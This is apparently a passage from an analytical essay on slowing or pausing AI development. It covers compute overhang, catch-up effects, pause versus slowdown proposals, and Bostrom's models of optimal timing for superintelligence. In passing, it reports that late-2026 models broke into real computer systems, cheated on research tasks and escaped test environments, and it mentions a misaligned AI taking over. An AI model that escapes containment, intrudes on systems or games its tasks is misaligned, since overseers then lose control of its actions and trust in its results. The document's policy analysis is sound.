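Safety researchers need time with models worth studying. Governments need time to hire people and write rules, and the EU's experience with its technical standards suggests they need more than they expect. Public understanding also takes time, but it may depend more on events, as Alexander thought, so voters might not learn much in a quiet year.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks an extra year would matter even if AI agents soon do most of the safety research. At each stage of development, people or AI agents have to learn how to make the next generation of models safe before a company builds it, and they fail if the stage is too short.

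For example, suppose agents do both safety and capabilities research ten times as fast as people. The time between two generations of models shrinks from a year to about five weeks. An experiment that has to run for two months can no longer finish in that time, however many agents work on it. Restraint would let the safety agents finish it before the capabilities agents build the next generation.

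Carlsmith complains that critics of restraint often avoid the possibility that humanity might survive only by slowing down. If they admit this possibility, he argues, then refusing to slow down amounts to planning to die in those cases. He wants governments and companies to develop ways to slow down now, so that they can use them if the evidence becomes more worrying.

Carlsmith doesn't expect limits on AI development to hold for decades. He calculates that, at Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because a pause would also slow algorithmic progress. He guesses that a large coalition could rely on limits on compute for at least a few years.

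Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to make humans more intelligent, so that the enhanced humans could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects such enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. He would rather use the time for automated alignment research, which might produce results before an agreement broke down. A halt would then have to leave safety teams enough compute and sufficiently capable models.

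### Overhang

Developers can quickly make up part of a delay once it ends by using chips, data or ideas that went unused during it. Limits on training data, research and standards could each create such an overhang.

- Data: In the earlier example of a lasting cap on training data, after three years the capped developer had reached the level its unrestricted rival reached after 23 months. If the cap then ended, the developer would have three years' growth in compute and all the withheld text. Its next model could make up the missing 13 months in one step.
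- Research: In the earlier example, five companies that kept their discoveries secret each became only about 1.25 times as efficient in a year. If they all published at the end of the year, each company's efficiency would rise about 2.4-fold almost at once.
- Standards: Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, but a regulator takes 18 months to approve any release. The public could then get three generations of progress in a single day, without having had time to adapt to the first two.

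The size of the jump depends on what the rule stops. If a research ban keeps people from discovering new ideas, companies have no backlog of them to use when it ends, although people would probably find the obvious ones quickly. If the ban only keeps companies from using ideas that everyone knows, they can adopt them all the day it ends.

None of these measures stops chips from improving. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, pointed out that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much after ten years. She thought lifting a pause gradually would help, but doubted that politicians would manage it well. The overhang, meaning the computing power that builds up unused during a pause, might be smaller than she feared if companies bought fewer chips while they couldn't use them.

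Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has a version of the argument that doesn't require a sudden end to the restriction. If a misaligned AI appears later, more computing power and better algorithms will be available to it, which makes it easier for it to take over. This is a reason to be wary of a slowdown that doesn't also slow progress in chips and algorithms. But defenders would have the better chips too, and might have used the time to secure them. Shah also worried that a slowdown would penalise careful developers most, and he preferred to spend his own effort on alignment.

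### When a year gained becomes half a year

One commenter on the Conjecture essay about accelerating problems thought that if AI looks a year more advanced today, the end point may come only half a year sooner. Investors still need time to raise their spending, manufacturers to make chips, and new researchers to learn the field. Better AI speeds these things up, but by less than a year.

The same reasoning applies in reverse. A rule that slows AI by a year now may delay the end point by only six months, because money, chips and trained people keep accumulating and developers catch up later. Safety researchers then gain a year now and lose half a year near the end:

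net gain = value of a year now − (years lost to catch-up × value of a year near the end)

If a year near the end is worth twice as much as a year now, the net gain is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the slowdown achieves nothing for safety. If it is worth ten times as much, the net gain is −4, so the slowdown does far more harm than good. With no catch-up, the gain is the full year.

The commenter thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and bad since then, though less bad than people assumed. The commenter also thought this view was fairly likely to prove wrong in hindsight, because good safety work might not have started until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

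The Conjecture writers put the turning point nearer GPT-2 and objected that the future of AI was less fixed than this. They saw large language models as partly a historical accident and thought a field that had developed differently might have built something safer. If so, a delay could change which kind of AI arrives as well as when. It could also lead to something worse, as early objectors to data rules predicted.

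If technologies follow an underlying trend, a big advance should be followed by slower progress until the trend catches up. But in preliminary data that researchers at AI Impacts collected on AI and other technologies, big advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, so the gains lasted. That is some evidence against the claim that half of a change disappears. However, the data set was small, and the researchers hadn't published the work or done any rigorous statistics.

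The fraction of the gained time that is later lost to catching up probably depends on what is limited. A limit on training data leaves investment, chips and most research untouched, so developers can prepare to catch up while it is in force. A limit on compute stops more of these at once and should leave developers with fewer resources for catching up.

### Whether to slow down now or later

Belrose's main argument was that a pause would lower the quality of safety research. Engineers make complex systems safe by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have forced alignment researchers to test their ideas on models no better than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She expected researchers to learn little more from such models.

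She regarded the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. By her account, this achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas about how AI systems would behave. Real progress, such as RLHF, came from working with capable models. She also thought these models were easier to align than people or animals, because researchers can inspect and change every parameter.

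This is a good argument against stopping before there is anything to study. But the years before 2020 are a poor test of a pause, because few people worked on alignment then and they had little money. Another writer replied that hardly anyone had yet made a serious effort at alignment theory. If a pause showed that researchers needed better models, they could end it and resume development slowly.

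The argument has also weakened since Belrose made it. The models of late 2026 have broken into real computer systems, cheated on research tasks and found training methods that reduce alignment failures in smaller models. Researchers could study them for years and still have more to explain. A pause now would leave researchers with much better models to study than they had in 2023.

A related claim is that safety work is most productive shortly before dangerous systems arrive. Two people in these discussions guessed, without measuring it, that a year of safety work with advanced models might be worth ten times as much as a year at the time they wrote, because researchers would be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones and more people would take the risk seriously. But some research has to happen in sequence, since people need time to discard a bad theory before they can find a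 better one, so adding many researchers in the final year can't entirely replace an earlier start.

If both the catch-up estimate and the tenfold guess are roughly right, people who want a slowdown should mostly save it for later and prepare in the meantime, for example by setting up inspections and agreeing on what would trigger a halt. Starting too early is also politically risky, because people may see nothing happen and refuse to stop again.

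However, nobody knows when AI development is nearing its last stages. Someone who waits for the most valuable year to slow it may wait too long, especially if AI agents speed up those stages. By late 2026 companies were pausing after real accidents, and METR reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure, so the case for waiting was much weaker than in 2022.

### A slowdown or a pause

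In 2026, after the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a LessWrong writer argued that governments should slow AI down rather than pause it. The writer argued that a pause would be hard to time, that alignment research might stall without better models, and that nobody would know when it was safe to end the pause. The writer wanted as much progress as AI made in 2025 to take five to ten years. Governments could start the slowdown as soon as possible and wouldn't have to end it until superintelligence arrived.

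Under such a slowdown, capabilities that were three years away at the 2025 rate would take 15 to 30 years to reach. Carlsmith expects limits on compute to hold reliably for far less time than that, so the proposal needs stronger enforcement than most pauses do.

Critics replied that most of the writer's objections apply to a slowdown too. A developer that keeps training larger models also has to know whether the next one is safe, and choosing how fast to proceed is as hard as deciding how to time a pause. A pause is easier for governments to enforce because its rule is simpler. One critic preferred to stop until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing models, then take one step and stop again.

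*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a milder measure, in which the leading laboratories agree to space out their deployments. Companies would find this easier to accept than the immediate six-month pause in training that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023. But they could still use new models internally, as they could under a test that only delays release.

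Carlsmith's view falls between a pause and a slowdown. He would keep restraint in place at every stage and give developers a realistic way to earn permission for the next one. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which people solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before. Under his approach, the pace of progress would depend on how quickly developers could show that their systems were safe. This gives them a reason to do the safety work, so it uses the time better than a pause until a fixed date or a slowdown to a fixed rate. Under an agreement between rival countries, however, inspectors might need to see a developer's most valuable secrets before they could approve anything.

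### People who die before the benefits arrive

Economic benefits are relatively easy to postpone, because most people will still be alive to enjoy them. If AI would make the world 10% richer, a year's delay would cost about a tenth of one year's income. Slower change could also have economic advantages. If AI would otherwise take over most office jobs within a decade, a delay would give workers longer to retrain and legislators longer to arrange an income for those who couldn't.

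About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases, a one-year delay would lead to roughly that many additional deaths. This is true even if the cures needed ten years of trials, since they would still arrive a year later. If there were only a 20% chance of such cures, the expected number of additional deaths would be about 12 million. For comparison, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths.

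The most detailed treatment of this trade-off is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

In his simplest model, the choice is to build superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, they have 1,400, because everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it therefore raises average life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

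Waiting is usually an option, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. At a rate of 10%, a 20% risk falls to 18% after a year. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
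| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to go ahead. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and research is fairly slow.

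His assumptions imply a simple stopping rule. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s the rate of safety progress, with s = −ln(1 − yearly reduction). It is worth waiting as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. A risk of 20% takes eight months to fall to that threshold, as in the table.

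Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, the best delay usually gets longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best delay gets shorter. Old and sick people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, while young and healthy people can wait longer.

The timing of safety research also matters. In another model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the system itself. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build AGI at once, if that were possible,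 and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

That advice is almost the opposite of slowing capabilities research today, but it depends on companies waiting to deploy AGI once they have built it. A company that rushed to build AGI before its competitors would face great pressure to deploy it. Bostrom also assumes that a finished system poses no danger until it is deployed, which is hard to accept after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments in 2026.

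In his models, regular safety tests help because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. This supports standards over a fixed delay, provided a bad result actually stops the launch.

### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote the results as support for speeding up, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible moral view, and worth examining separately. The 97% figure was meant only as the level of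 risk below which average life expectancy rises in the model, not as an acceptable risk.

Carlsmith's objection undermines the numbers more. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual rate is about 0.75%. The stopping rule is very sensitive to this rate. At 0.75%, the threshold in the example falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay for an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to more than 11 years. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so more of them would die during a long delay than this rate suggests. But for a delay of a year or two, Carlsmith's figure is clearly more accurate.

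Carlsmith also thinks it would be a glaring omission to ignore future generations. Their main interest is in humanity surviving, so for them the drawback of waiting is the risk of some other catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. A year's delay is then worth it if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He thinks a reduction of that size should be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

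Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier calculation of this kind, was less favourable to waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Carlsmith agrees that restraint has limits, and criticises advocates who would keep a halt in place until somebody proved AI safe, or who would impose one for a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly that risk was falling.

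In these models, the only downside of a delay is lost time. In practice, a short pause might become a permanent ban, or an exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. Belrose feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulation, but concentrated power is one of his main concerns about international restraint. These risks are very hard to put into a formula, and they probably grow with the length of the delay.

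### When a one-year delay is worth it

The last table combines Carlsmith's death rates with the estimate of catch-up. The reductions in risk it lists are invented, and it assumes an initial extinction risk of 10% and no political side effects. Under these assumptions, a full year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit people alive today, or by about 0.1 points if only humanity's long-term survival counts. With Bostrom's death rate, the reduction needed to benefit people alive today would be 2.2 points.

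| When the year is gained | Reduction in risk from that year | Lost through later catch-up | For people alive today | For humanity's long-term survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 points | Nothing | Good | Good |
| Now | 0.6 points | Nothing | Neutral | Good |
| Now | 0.1 points | Nothing | Bad | Neutral |
| Now | 1 point | Half a year near the end, worth 1 point | Slightly bad | About neutral |
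| Now | 0.5 points | Half a year near the end, worth 2.5 points | Bad | Bad |
| Near the end | 5 points | Nothing | Good | Good |
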